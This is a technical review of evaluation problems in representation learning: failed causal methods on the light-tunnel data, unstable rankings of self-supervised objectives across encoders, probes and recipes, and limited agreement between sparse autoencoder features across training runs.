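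A fairer test would compare the 0.64 with the score of a probe that sees only the true colours. Yao and colleagues propose a more general solution, the T-MEX score. For every pair of a block of code entries and a factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are independent given all the other factors. T-MEX counts the pairs whose test result differs from the theoretical prediction, so 0 is perfect. Even a perfect code can score above 0 by chance. With three factors, three blocks, a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real link, the expected score is at most 0.05 × 6 + 0.10 × 3 = 0.6. The score also depends on the quality of the test, since a weak test can miss leaked information.

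### CITRIS: failure with and without noise

CITRIS learns from sequences. It assumes that each state depends only on the one before, that factors do not influence one another within the same step, and that the researcher knows which factor an intervention changed at each step. Its theory explicitly allows for noisy observations.

The researchers recorded 100,000 steps. Red and θ₁ wandered at random, green drifted towards red, blue drifted towards green, and θ₂ moved towards or away from θ₁ depending on whether blue or red was brighter. At 70% of the steps, on average, the computer also set one of the factors to a random value.

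CITRIS assigns groups of code entries to factors. To score it, the researchers predicted every factor from every group. A factor's own group should give an R² near 1, and the other groups should give values near 0. The averages over five runs were far from this:

| | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Own group (average) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| Other groups (highest value) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

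These scores are poor even taking the multiview erratum into account. For this evaluation, the researchers drew all five settings independently, so one factor cannot predict another. A value above 0.6 in the wrong place therefore means that the encoder extracted much information about at least one factor and stored it outside that factor's group. Rank correlations, a second measure from the original CITRIS paper, show the same pattern.

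CITRIS allows for noise and did no better without it, which suggests that the optimisation failed. Gamella and colleagues could not find the cause. They tried a simpler model of the dynamics, a code with as many entries as factors, a fixed assignment of entries to factors and twice as many training epochs, but none of these improved the final score. CITRIS has many parts that interact during training, and they suspect that one failing part may impair the others. A version of the test with only the three colours might help identify the failing part.

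### How strong is the evidence that small choices matter?

The light-tunnel paper claims a drastic effect from preprocessing and implementation decisions, and its appendix mentions three such details.

The contrastive method failed whenever the random terms that generate the factors had a non-zero mean. In theory this shouldn't matter, because the unknown mixing function could absorb a constant offset. The researchers could remove the offset in the tunnel because they knew the factors, but this isn't possible when the factors are unknown. The method's code included only a shallow network for images, and the researchers found it useful to replace this with a slightly deeper one with four convolutional layers.

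The third detail is that the developers of CITRIS had used an additional loss, which requires the true factors, to choose among checkpoints. Gamella and colleagues used the ordinary training loss instead, because the true factors would be unknown in a real application. This could have put CITRIS at a disadvantage, but scores during training did not indicate that the change led to worse models being chosen.

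These remarks are plausible, but the paper does not report scores with and without each change, so readers cannot judge the size of the effects. The only systematic search covers ordinary hyperparameters, and Gamella and colleagues conclude from it that performance is not particularly sensitive to them. In their discussion section, however, they list hyperparameter values among the decisions on which the methods depend.

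The contrastive method's average scores ranged only from 0.18 to 0.36 across 54 configurations with three seeds each. The table calls this score R², but at the main experiment's settings it is 0.287, almost identical to the reported MCC of 0.285, so the label may be wrong. Four of the 18 CITRIS configurations, all with the highest learning rate, failed because training diverged. The best of the others reached an R² of only 0.19 for a factor's own group.

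Tuning therefore did not make either method work, at least within the ranges searched. But scores that are poor everywhere cannot vary much, so the search tells us little about how sensitive the methods are to their settings when they do work. A search on the simulated data, where the contrastive method reached 0.891, would be more informative because it could show whether that success depends on a narrow choice of settings.

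The multiview search, which covered 27 configurations, has one clear exception, at the highest of the three values tested for a temperature parameter. At temperatures of 0.1 and 1, the R² for red was between 0.74 and 0.81 in every configuration. At 10 it fell to between 0.46 and 0.73, with the lowest values at the two higher learning rates. Blue fell less, and green hardly changed. So the only result that came close to success was also the only one that a bad setting could spoil, and a researcher who had tested only the highest temperature would have reported that the method loses information about red.

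The CITRIS scores for the wrong groups are also inconsistent. With the same code length, batch size and learning rate, the score is 0.620 in the main experiment and 0.207 in the search. The standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.06, so different seeds are unlikely to explain the gap. The paper defines the score as the highest value outside the diagonal of the matrix, but the table for the search doesn't define it and may contain averages. Until this is clear, the lower figure can't be taken as an improvement due to tuning. The score for a factor's own group also differs, 0.092 in one place and 0.193 in the other, but both are so low that the conclusion is the same.

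### Larger benchmarks

A single apparatus with five settings can expose a failure, but it covers only one kind of mixing function. *CausalVerse* instead uses detailed simulations of 24 scenes in four domains, with 200,000 images and 3 million video frames, according to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026). Like the labelled check in the light tunnel, the benchmark's supervised upper bound helps distinguish information the images lack from information a method failed to find.

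Some of the physical scenes in *CausalVerse* are harder than the tunnel because a picture doesn't show every factor. The scene with a cylinder and a spring has five factors, and the scene with a ball on a slope has seven. A picture shows quantities such as how far the spring is compressed or how far the ball slid. It doesn't show the stiffness of the spring, which a method is meant to infer from the visible quantities using the physical laws.

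Scenes governed by physical laws also make scoring harder. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with four factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code that keeps only temperature and current therefore loses no information, but the usual metrics cannot distinguish it from one that has lost the information in two factors. The metrics can also overrate a code that has lost information. In one of their tests, the disentanglement part of the DCI score remained perfect after an encoder had dropped nine of ten independent factors.

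The Dialogue paper varied the training objective but kept the causal constraints the same in two *CausalVerse* settings, one with images and one with video. It reports two scores for agreement with the true factors. In one comparison, a contrastive objective scored 0.36 and 0.92, while a clustering objective scored 0.16 and 0.80. In another, the scores were 0.62 and 0.94 against 0.48 and 0.88. The theory is about the causal constraints, but an ordinary choice about the rest of the objective more than halved one of the scores in the first comparison.

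### Ten reruns of one method

The light-tunnel experiments applied existing methods to new data. In *Causal Representation Learning on High-Dimensional Data*, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed (2026) tried the easier task of reproducing published results. They chose CausalVAE, a variational autoencoder with a causal graph among its latent variables. Its public code covers only two of the original paper's four datasets, Pendulum and Flow Noise, which consist of simple simulated images with four factors each.

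They ran the code ten times on each and used two scores, MIC and TIC, to measure how strongly each code entry depends on its factor. Both scores go up to 100.

| | Pendulum, MIC | Pendulum, TIC | Flow Noise, MIC | Flow Noise, TIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 81.6 ± 1.9 | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 56.4 ± 1.6 |
| All ten runs | 69.1 ± 21.7 | 56.0 ± 19.5 | 57.3 ± 26.6 | 47.9 ± 25.4 |
| Without best and worst | 74.7 ± 6.9 | 60.7 ± 6.6 | 61.1 ± 22.7 | 51.4 ± 21.9 |
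| Best five | 81.2 ± 5.9 | 66.9 ± 6.7 | 74.1 ± 1.0 | 64.6 ± 1.2 |

The averages suggest that some runs collapsed completely. On Pendulum, the best and worst MIC must add up to about 93. The top five runs averaged 81, so the best was at least 81 and the worst was no higher than about 13. On Flow Noise, the spread is still large without the worst run, so probably more than one run collapsed there.

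The gap may have a different explanation on each dataset. On Flow Noise, the five best runs match or beat the published scores, so a researcher who discarded failed runs could have obtained the original numbers with this code. On Pendulum, even the five best runs fall 14 points short on both scores. Selecting the better half of the runs isn't enough to explain that shortfall, and the original experiments may have used a setting or scoring rule that the public code doesn't contain.

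The scoring rule alone can greatly change a model's score. Four code entries can be assigned to four factors in 24 ways. For one β-VAE trained on Flow Noise, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed found that the MIC ranged from 13% to 67% depending on the assignment.

They also describe how research groups trained on different parts of CelebA, a set of over 200,000 face photographs. CausalVAE used 20,000 pictures, a second method used a random 20,000, a third used 30,000, and a fourth used nearly all of them. Without published lists of the chosen pictures, nobody can know how much of the difference between their scores comes from the methods. The causal graphs that researchers assume for these photographs are also doubtful, and one of them makes gender a cause of whether a person's eyes are open.

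To simplify comparisons, Sadeghi and Abd Almageed propose a single overall score, the area of a diagram with one axis for each metric, constructed so that the order of the axes doesn't matter. On Pendulum, β-VAE scores highest (0.590), followed by a conditional VAE (0.586), and CausalVAE scores lowest (0.534).

According to the formula, this area divided by its maximum is the average of the rescaled metrics, so the ranking depends on which metrics are included. Two of the eight, FID and KID, both measure how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, and CausalVAE comes last on both. If only KID is left out, the averages become 0.53 for both β-VAE and the conditional VAE and 0.61 for CausalVAE, which moves from last place to first. Three of the metrics are also rescaled by the best and worst results in the comparison, so adding a fourth method could change the scores of the three existing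 methods. The separate results are more useful than the average. CausalVAE has the highest MIC (0.74, against 0.41 and 0.43) but reconstructs pictures less accurately than the other two.

### Has any method passed since?

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published report of a method that recovers all five settings of the light tunnel. Researchers use the data for other purposes. *CIDER-FM* (2026), for example, takes the recorded brightness settings as given and predicts how red light affects one of the sensors, with the filter angles hidden. It uses the tunnel's simulator to choose which experiments to learn from, then fixes that choice before testing on real measurements. This doesn't test whether a method can find the factors in pictures.

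The most encouraging recent result comes from a robot arm. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) reports an MCC of at least 0.94 for three joints seen by one camera, and successful separation of all six joints with two cameras. The joint angles varied independently, which makes the task easier than it is with the tunnel's linked factors but also removes one source of inflated MCC scores. Each joint moves a visible part of the arm, whereas the tunnel's filter angles affect the image only faintly, so testing the method on the tunnel's photographs would provide a useful comparison.

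## Does the ranking of self-supervised methods survive a change of encoder, recipe or test?

Researchers seldom claim that self-supervised methods recover the true factors behind the data, so they rank the methods by how useful their representations are. They train an encoder with each method on the same unlabelled data, freeze the encoders, and compare the accuracy of probes trained on their outputs. Anyone who uses this ranking to choose a method assumes the order would be similar with a different encoder, training recipe or test.

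*Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer, 2019) tested whether the ranking survives a change of encoder. It compared four pretext tasks, which are the tasks used to train self-supervised encoders. In the rotation task, the network predicts whether a picture is upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the exemplar task, it learns to recognise distorted copies of the same picture. The other two tasks are to predict where one patch of a picture lies relative to another, and to work out how nine patches were shuffled. The table gives the accuracy (%) of a linear probe on ImageNet for four networks at the same width setting.

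| Pretext task | RevNet50 | ResNet50 v2 | ResNet50 v1 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 50.4 | 47.5 | 43.4 | 14.6 |
| Exemplar | 45.6 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 28.3 |
| Relative patch location | 45.0 | 46.7 | 50.5 | 29.4 |
| Jigsaw | 43.7 | 41.3 | 45.4 | 21.1 |

The two versions of ResNet50 differ only in the order of operations inside their blocks, but rotation is the best task for one and the worst for the other. Supervised accuracy does not predict this, since RevNet50, ResNet50 v2 and VGG19 all reach between 74% and 76% when trained with labels. Relative patch location, a task from 2015, had previously scored 36.2% but reached 51.4% with a better-suited network, more than any self-supervised result that other groups had published by then.

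### Counting swapped pairs

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every pair of methods and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). Without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Four pretext tasks make six pairs. Exemplar and relative patch location both rank above jigsaw with RevNet50 and with ResNet50 v1, but the other four pairs switch order between the two encoders, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. The rankings for RevNet50 and ResNet50 v2 differ on only one pair, so τ = 0.67.

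The methods rank in the same order with ResNet50 v1 and VGG19 (τ = 1), although every score is 19 to 29 points lower with VGG19. For two methods to swap places, the stronger one's score must fall relative to the weaker one's by more than its lead. Relative patch location leads exemplar by 3.6 points with ResNet50 v1. Its score falls 2.5 points more than exemplar's with VGG19, so it still leads by 1.1 points.

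τ does not account for the size of the gaps, so a swap between two nearly equal methods counts as much as a swap between methods seven points apart. τ is therefore best read alongside the scores.

### Eight objectives on three graph encoders

*What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio, 2026) is the most thorough recent test. It uses graphs, in which each data point is a node with links to others. The six main datasets are three citation networks, two networks of Amazon products and one of computer scientists. Cora, a citation network, contains 2,708 scientific papers and the citations between them. Each paper has a list of the words it uses, and the probe predicts the paper's topic.

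The researchers trained each of three encoders with each of eight objectives, using ten seeds per combination. The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, the graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them up, and the graph Transformer learns a weight for each neighbour. All three have two layers and are 256 units wide. The objectives cover the main families of self-supervision. They include GraphCL, which contrasts altered views of the graph, BGRL, which predicts the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder, and GraphMAE, which reconstructs masked features. All eight used the same recipe of 300 updates, with a fixed optimiser and learning rate.

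They also scored every encoder before training. Even with random weights, a GCN mixes each paper's words with those of the papers it cites, which helps to identify the topic. This untrained-encoder control shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the data alone. The training gain is the trained score minus the untrained score. The table gives the accuracy (%) on Cora.

| Objective | GCN | GIN | Graph Transformer |
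|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 73.1 | 41.7 | 49.7 |
| GraphCL | 82.2 | 81.0 | 75.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 81.9 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| BGRL | 81.3 | 62.8 | 69.6 |
| VICReg | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.2 |
| GraphMAE | 79.8 | 74.3 | 67.3 |
| AFGRL | 79.3 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
| DGI | 77.7 | 66.7 | 72.2 |
| GraphDINO | 77.3 | 62.8 | 56.5 |

GraphCL scores about the same with a GCN and a GIN, but training raises the GCN's score by 9 points and the GIN's by 39. AFGRL ranks sixth with the GCN and first with the Transformer. Training with GraphDINO raises the Transformer's score by only 7 points, while every other objective raises it by at least 17.

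The control also helped the team find mistakes in their own code. An early version of DGI scored 33.7% on a larger citation graph with a nearest-neighbour rule, while the untrained encoder scored 53.3%. Without that comparison, the team might have accepted 33.7% as a weak result. DGI's objective compares the real graph with a scrambled copy, and the code had normalised the two separately, which gave the network an easy way to tell them apart. Correcting this raised the score to 52.9%.

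A second baseline uses no encoder. It averages each paper's word features with those of its neighbours, twice, and gives the result to a linear classifier. When each representation could use the better of two probes, this baseline reached 82.0% on Cora, against an average of 80.1% for the eight pretrained GCNs. The pretrained average was lower on all six datasets, though the difference on PubMed was within the uncertainty. But with only the study's default probe, the averaged features reached 71.5% on Cora, 8.5 points below the pretrained GCNs.

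### Which changes reorder the methods?

Copetti and colleagues changed one part of the experiment at a time and compared the rankings of eight objectives before and after each change. Eight objectives make 28 pairs, so each value of τ corresponds to a specific number of pairs that swapped order.

| What changed | Median τ | Swapped pairs out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation statistics inside the encoder | 1.00 | 0 |
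| Type of linear probe | 0.93 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour rule instead of a linear probe | 0.79 | 3 |
| Encoder | 0.57 | 6 |

When the encoder changed, agreement between the rankings of methods ranged from 0.21 to 0.93 in individual comparisons. Some reordering would occur even with the same encoder, because the scores vary with the seed. To measure this, the researchers divided the ten seeds into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways and compared the rankings from the two groups. In 15 of 18 comparisons between encoders, agreement was clearly lower than between groups of seeds on the same encoder, so changing the encoder usually reordered the methods more than seed variation would explain.

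Even a change of hardware and software can swap a few pairs of objectives in the ranking. Retraining seven of the objectives with the same seeds on a different setup gave a τ between 0.71 and 1.00 relative to the original rankings. The scores can also be too close for a ranking to mean much. On Amazon Photo, all eight objectives with a GCN score between 91.5% and 92.4%.

Changing the recipe affected the ranking about as much as changing the encoder. Each objective used its own best optimiser and learning rate, chosen on validation data from ten combinations. On Cora and CiteSeer, agreement between the resulting rankings and those from the shared recipe ranged from 0.43 (eight swapped pairs) to 0.86 (two). These rankings use only five seeds, so part of the reordering may be noise. The 95% interval for the lowest value runs from 0.36 to 0.86.

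GraphMAE shows that at least some of the change is real. With the Transformer on Cora, it rose from seventh place to second and gained 8.9 points. The shared recipe had trained it for too long at that learning rate. Its validation accuracy peaked after 50 to 75 updates, and by the 300th its test accuracy had fallen by more than ten points.

The largest reversal occurred on a citation graph of 169,343 papers. When the task was to predict a paper's subject, the GIN and Transformer rankings of the eight objectives had a τ of −0.79, so about 25 of the 28 pairs swapped order. This result comes from only three seeds per combination. On the same graph, seven of the eight objectives made the GIN better than the untrained encoder at predicting subject, but all eight made it worse at predicting publication year.

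GraphCL ranked near the top most consistently. It came first in 13 of the 18 combinations of main dataset and encoder and in the top three in 17. After the optimiser and learning rate were tuned, it was in the top three in all nine combinations tested but first in only three. A reader could therefore reasonably expect GraphCL to do well on a similar graph, but not necessarily to rank first.

Differences between objectives can also be too large for a change of encoder to matter. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, trained six objectives with an identical encoder on tiny synthetic images. One patch of each image showed a random bit that determined the correct action. An objective that predicts its own future representation does not reward keeping an unpredictable bit, and a probe recovered it with an accuracy of only 0.51 to 0.56, where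 guessing gives 0.50. The accuracy barely changed as the representation grew from 16 to 1,024 numbers. An otherwise similar objective that also predicted rewards scored at least 0.9 at every size. The experiment varied only the length of the representation, not the type of network, but it shows that some rankings are stable because only one of the objectives keeps the information being tested.

### Why can a training gain collapse while the ranking holds?

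The normalisation statistics in the table above belong to batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal signal and divide it by a standard deviation. During training, these layers keep running averages of both values for later use. In an untrained encoder, the stored mean is still 0 and the stored variance is still 1, so these layers leave the signals almost unchanged. On Coauthor CS, the network of computer scientists, the untrained GCN produced vectors about 25 times shorter than the trained GCNs did.

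Short vectors are a problem for a probe that trains only briefly. One common probe takes 100 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01, which moves each weight by roughly 1 at most. If the inputs are 25 times smaller, the classifier needs weights 25 times larger to give the same output, and training ends before it reaches them. The average training gain on Coauthor CS was 9.5 points with this probe and 1.5 with the study's default probe, which rescales its inputs and trains for longer.

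Copetti and colleagues confirmed the explanation by multiplying whole representations by a single number. A linear classifier can undo this scaling by changing its weights, so it has the same information available. They applied the short probe to encoders from three seeds.

| Change to the vectors | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.9 | +9.6 |
| Same average length for all | 90.6 | 91.8 | +1.2 |
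| All divided by 10 | 26.0 | 92.0 | +66.1 |
| All multiplied by 10 | 91.2 | 89.5 | −1.7 |

A researcher using the same encoders and labels could therefore report that training adds 66 points or subtracts 2. With standardised inputs, the short probe showed a gain of 2.3 points in all four cases.

Recomputing the normalisation statistics from one pass over the unlabelled graph had a similar effect to matching the lengths. The gain under the short probe fell from 9.5 to 1.8 points, almost entirely because the untrained encoder's score rose. That rise does not change the ranking of the eight objectives, because they all share the same untrained encoder. For example, if two objectives score 92% and 91%, raising the untrained score from 82% to 90% reduces their gains from 10 and 9 points to 2 and 1.

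A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the measured gain from training has the right size, or even the right sign. On Roman-empire, a graph of words from a Wikipedia article, training a GIN appeared to lower the score by 13.7 points on average with the stored statistics and to raise it by 10.3 points with recomputed ones. Almost all of this difference came from the untrained encoder, whose score fell from 68.8% to 45.6%, while the trained encoders' average rose from 55.1% to 56.0%.

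Published gains are hard to compare for the same reason. Copetti and colleagues read the evaluation code of eight public projects and found probes trained for 100 to 5,000 Adam steps, some with rescaled inputs and some without. One project used test accuracy to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop pretraining.

### Layers, pooling and probes in large encoders

Researchers using large vision and language models also have to choose how to get a representation from the model, because a transformer has no single obvious output vector. It splits a picture into patches, or a text into tokens, and computes a vector for each at every layer. Many vision models add an extra vector, the CLS token, to summarise the whole picture. To get one vector per picture, a researcher has to choose a layer and a way of combining the patch vectors.

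Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, fitted more than 144,000 linear probes to 15 vision models and nine language models, taking vectors from up to eight places within each layer. The best place improved accuracy over the usual choice, the final layer's output, by up to 10 points for vision models and up to 4 for language models. For vision models, they also tested always using the activations inside the final layer's feedforward network. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over 18 datasets for four models of the same size.

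| Model | Final output | Final activations | Best place for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 66.0 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| DINOv2 | 78.0 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| AIMv2 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.5 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column. The last column is an upper limit, since the researchers chose the best place using test scores. Part of the improvement in the middle column may also come from vector length, because the activations usually have more entries than the final output and so give the probe more inputs.

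Rankings on single datasets are less stable than rankings on the averages. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, AIMv2 leads with 71.6%, followed by DINOv2 with 70.1% and DINOv3 with 67.1%. Using the final activations reverses the order, with DINOv3 at 72.9%, DINOv2 at 72.2% and AIMv2 at 71.3%.

No language model overtook another on a benchmark of 24 classification tasks when the vectors came from about 60% of the way through the network, after a normalisation step. All nine average scores rose by 2.0 to 3.5 points. Gemma3 1B, Llama3 3B and Qwen3 8B, which had scored between 57.6% and 59.1%, tied at 61.1%.

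How a test combines patch features can favour one family of methods. According to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025), masked autoencoders spread information over the patches, while methods that match altered views tend to gather it in one global vector. A linear probe on a global vector may therefore understate what a masked autoencoder has learned. An attentive probe addresses this by learning how much weight to give each patch. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports separate scores for its encoders using the patch average, the CLS token and an attentive probe, so readers can check whether a lead depends on this choice.

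Even a single paper may not use the same rule throughout. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) joins the CLS tokens of the last four layers for its small transformer, but joins one CLS token to the average patch token for its larger one. It also standardises the vectors so that the probe's learning rate does not need tuning for each model, which is sensible given how strongly scale affected the short probe on graphs. Kolesnikov and colleagues warned in 2019 that linear evaluation is sensitive to the learning-rate schedule and can take many passes through the data to converge.

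Non-linear probes can change the ranking more. In *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026), the ranking changed substantially when a small neural network replaced the linear probe or when the encoder was trained further. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) reports that the self-supervised method SwAV beat a supervised encoder with a linear probe (82.7% to 76.5%) but lost with a non-linear one (85.1% to 88.3%). How much the choice of test matters can also depend on the encoder. For video, *A Large-Scale Analysis on Contextual Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning* (2025) found that training the whole network beat linear probing by about 20% with one encoder and 40% with another.

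These tests measure different things. A linear probe is informative for someone who plans to search or sort by the frozen vectors, but anyone retraining the whole encoder should compare the methods after retraining.

### Do small leads on ImageNet carry over?

New self-supervised methods for images often beat their predecessors on ImageNet by about one point. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested whether these leads hold on similar test sets. They fitted a linear classifier on ImageNet to ResNet-50 encoders trained with each of 12 methods, then tested the classifiers on the usual validation images and five variants. ReaL has the same images with corrected labels, v2 has new images collected in the same way, Rendition has artistic renderings, Sketch has drawings, and Adversarial has natural photographs that most networks misclassify.

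The table shows DINO's lead in points over two other methods. The last column, calculated from the published ranks, gives τ between the ranking of all 12 methods on the validation pictures and their ranking on each variant.

| Test pictures | DINO minus MoCo | DINO minus Barlow Twins | τ for all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | +0.7 | +1.9 | |
| ReaL | +0.1 | +1.4 | 0.91 |
| v2 | +0.3 | +1.8 | 0.79 |
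| Rendition | −5.5 | −1.3 | 0.45 |
| Sketch | −6.9 | −2.4 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.61 |

A lead of nearly two points held on new photographs of the same kind but not on drawings. Ozbulak and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between validation accuracy and accuracy on v2. The correlation is so high mainly because the 12 methods differ widely in validation accuracy, from 66.5% to 75.1%. Methods with similar accuracy still change order. VICReg, Barlow Twins, BYOL and OBoW all score between 59.6% and 59.8% on v2, which has 10,000 images. The standard error of each score is about 0.5 points, so their order on v2 carries almost no information.

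MoCo leads the next method by 4.5 points on about 50,000 drawings, far more than the choice of test pictures could explain. But the study tested only one network per method, each trained by its developers with their own recipe, so the lead may come from MoCo's recipe or a lucky seed rather than its objective. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with fifty copies of ResNet-50, the seed alone affected results on some altered pictures much more than on ordinary ones.

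Ozbulak and colleagues combined the scores in two ways to reduce the dependence on one test set. MoCo comes first in an average weighted by the number of images. OBoW comes first in the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and so is sensitive to relative differences between low ones. OBoW ranks first there because of its score on Adversarial, which is 3.3% compared with 1.8% for MoCo, and it ranks no higher than fifth on any other variant.

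### One recipe for all, or separate tuning for each?

A shared recipe shows how changing only the objective affects results under one group of settings, but those settings may suit some objectives badly. Copetti and colleagues used batch normalisation in every encoder under their shared recipe. When they later selected settings separately for each objective, only 17 of the 48 selected configurations kept it.

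Tuning each method separately shows instead how well it can do after a given amount of searching. In the graph study, the researchers drew 16 random configurations for each objective, varying the encoder's width and depth, the normalisation, the learning rate, the training length and the objective's own settings, and added the shared recipe as a seventeenth. For each objective, they chose the configuration that did best on validation data and retrained it with five new seeds. They ran this search only for the GCN. On Cora, tuning raised the score of GraphDINO, the weakest objective, by 5.4 points and that of GraphCL, the strongest, by 1.6, so the shared recipe had exaggerated the gap between them.

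But several things now differ between the methods. If GraphCL with one layer beats DGI with three, we learn which complete pipeline did better, but we can't isolate the effect of the objective. The result also holds only for that search, which is fair only if every method gets the same number of attempts. A change that helps every method can also alter their ranking if it helps some more than others. In *The Impact of Semantic Pairs on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Alkhalefi, Leontidis and Zhong (2025) kept training conditions the same but replaced two altered copies of one picture with two pictures of the same kind of object. Results improved consistently, and SimCLR benefited most.

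BGRL's result on the large citation graph depended on whether it used the shared recipe or its developers' own. When the task was to predict subjects, the shared recipe left it 0.6 points below its untrained encoder. With its developers' recipe, which uses a three-layer encoder and 10,000 updates, it reached 71.3%, against 69.5% for the matching untrained encoder. This gain depended on the settings of a small extra network that BGRL uses only during training. When the team gave this network their usual normalisation and activation function instead of the ones in the reference code, accuracy fell to 67.9%, again below the untrained encoder. The shared-recipe result is accurate for those settings, but it does not show that BGRL fails on this graph.

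Someone choosing a method for a particular dataset can tune several and pick the one that scores best on validation data. They can then expect the score that method gets on fresh test data, which may be lower than the best score in the table. On PubMed, GraphCL scored best on the validation data, and it beat the simple averaged features by 1.7 points on the test data. VICReg beat them by 3.0 points, but this could only be known from the test results.

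## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in a language model each time?

Many entries in a language model's activation vectors respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder instead describes the vector for each token (a word or part of a word) with a few features from a long list.

For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

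ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The function σ sets most entries of the long vector z to zero. The columns of W_dec are the features. Each is a direction in the space of activations, and the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of the few features whose entries in z are not zero, plus a constant. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z),

where R is a penalty that favours sparse codes. In the older design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and R is the L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of z. A TopK autoencoder needs no such penalty, because its σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

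Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it, often with the help of another language model. A complete list of labelled features might let them check safety properties, such as whether a model ever lies. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this assumes there is one correct list. If the features belong to the language model and not to one training run of the autoencoder, a second run with a new seed should find them again.

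### Matching features between two runs

Two runs can learn the same features in a different order, so researchers have to match features across runs before comparing them. They usually measure the cosine similarity between the features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and count a pair as the same feature if the similarity is at least 0.7. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, so 0.7 is far above chance. The threshold is still lenient, because it allows the two directions to be up to 46 degrees apart.

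The pairing can follow either of two rules. Suppose run A has features A1 and A2, run B has B1 and B2, and their similarities are as follows.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

If each feature in A may take its nearest match, A1 and A2 both match B1 and both count as found. If the matching must be one-to-one, as in the MCC, A1 is paired with B1 and A2 with B2, so A2 has no adequate match. In practice the two rules nearly always agree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the sets of features matched under each rule overlapped by 98%.

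Whether the encoder also has to match may matter more. Each feature's row in W_enc determines when it is active, and two features can point in similar directions but respond to different text.

### Why do the estimates range from 30% to 75%?

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders that differed only in the seed for their initial weights. They matched features one-to-one between runs, and counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two runs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. With about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M, two runs shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

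Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. For each feature in one run, they looked for the nearest match in each of the other 95 runs, comparing only decoder directions, and calculated the share of those runs that contained a match. This reappearance rate averaged about 75%. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 8% to 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

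An average reappearance rate of 0.75 means that a run shares about 75% of its features with another run, so it measures the same kind of thing as the 30%. But the two studies used different language models and layers, one had a stricter matching rule than the other, and the dictionary (the full set of features) was eight times as large on Llama. Nobody can tell from these two numbers how much each difference contributes to the gap between them.

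Both studies trained dictionaries of about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M, which allows a closer comparison. In the three layers that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, 53% to 57% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, so two runs must share at least 50% on average. Paulo and Belrose found 42%, even though they trained for longer, which generally increases the overlap. Differences in model and dictionary size therefore can't explain the whole gap between the studies. The stricter matching rule probably explains some of it. The type of activation may also contribute, since one study used the output of a feedforward layer and the other used the residual stream, the main channel that passes information between layers.

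In both studies, every run used the same data in the same order. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) also did this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and they warn that it probably makes runs easier to match. A laboratory that shuffles its data differently might therefore find less overlap than these figures suggest.

### What do the unstable features do?

A feature that appears in only one run could be noise or an important concept that the other runs missed. To find out which, Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse it became. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, versus 0.44% for stable ones). Even so, removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction far more. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions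 more when they fed the altered reconstruction back into the model.

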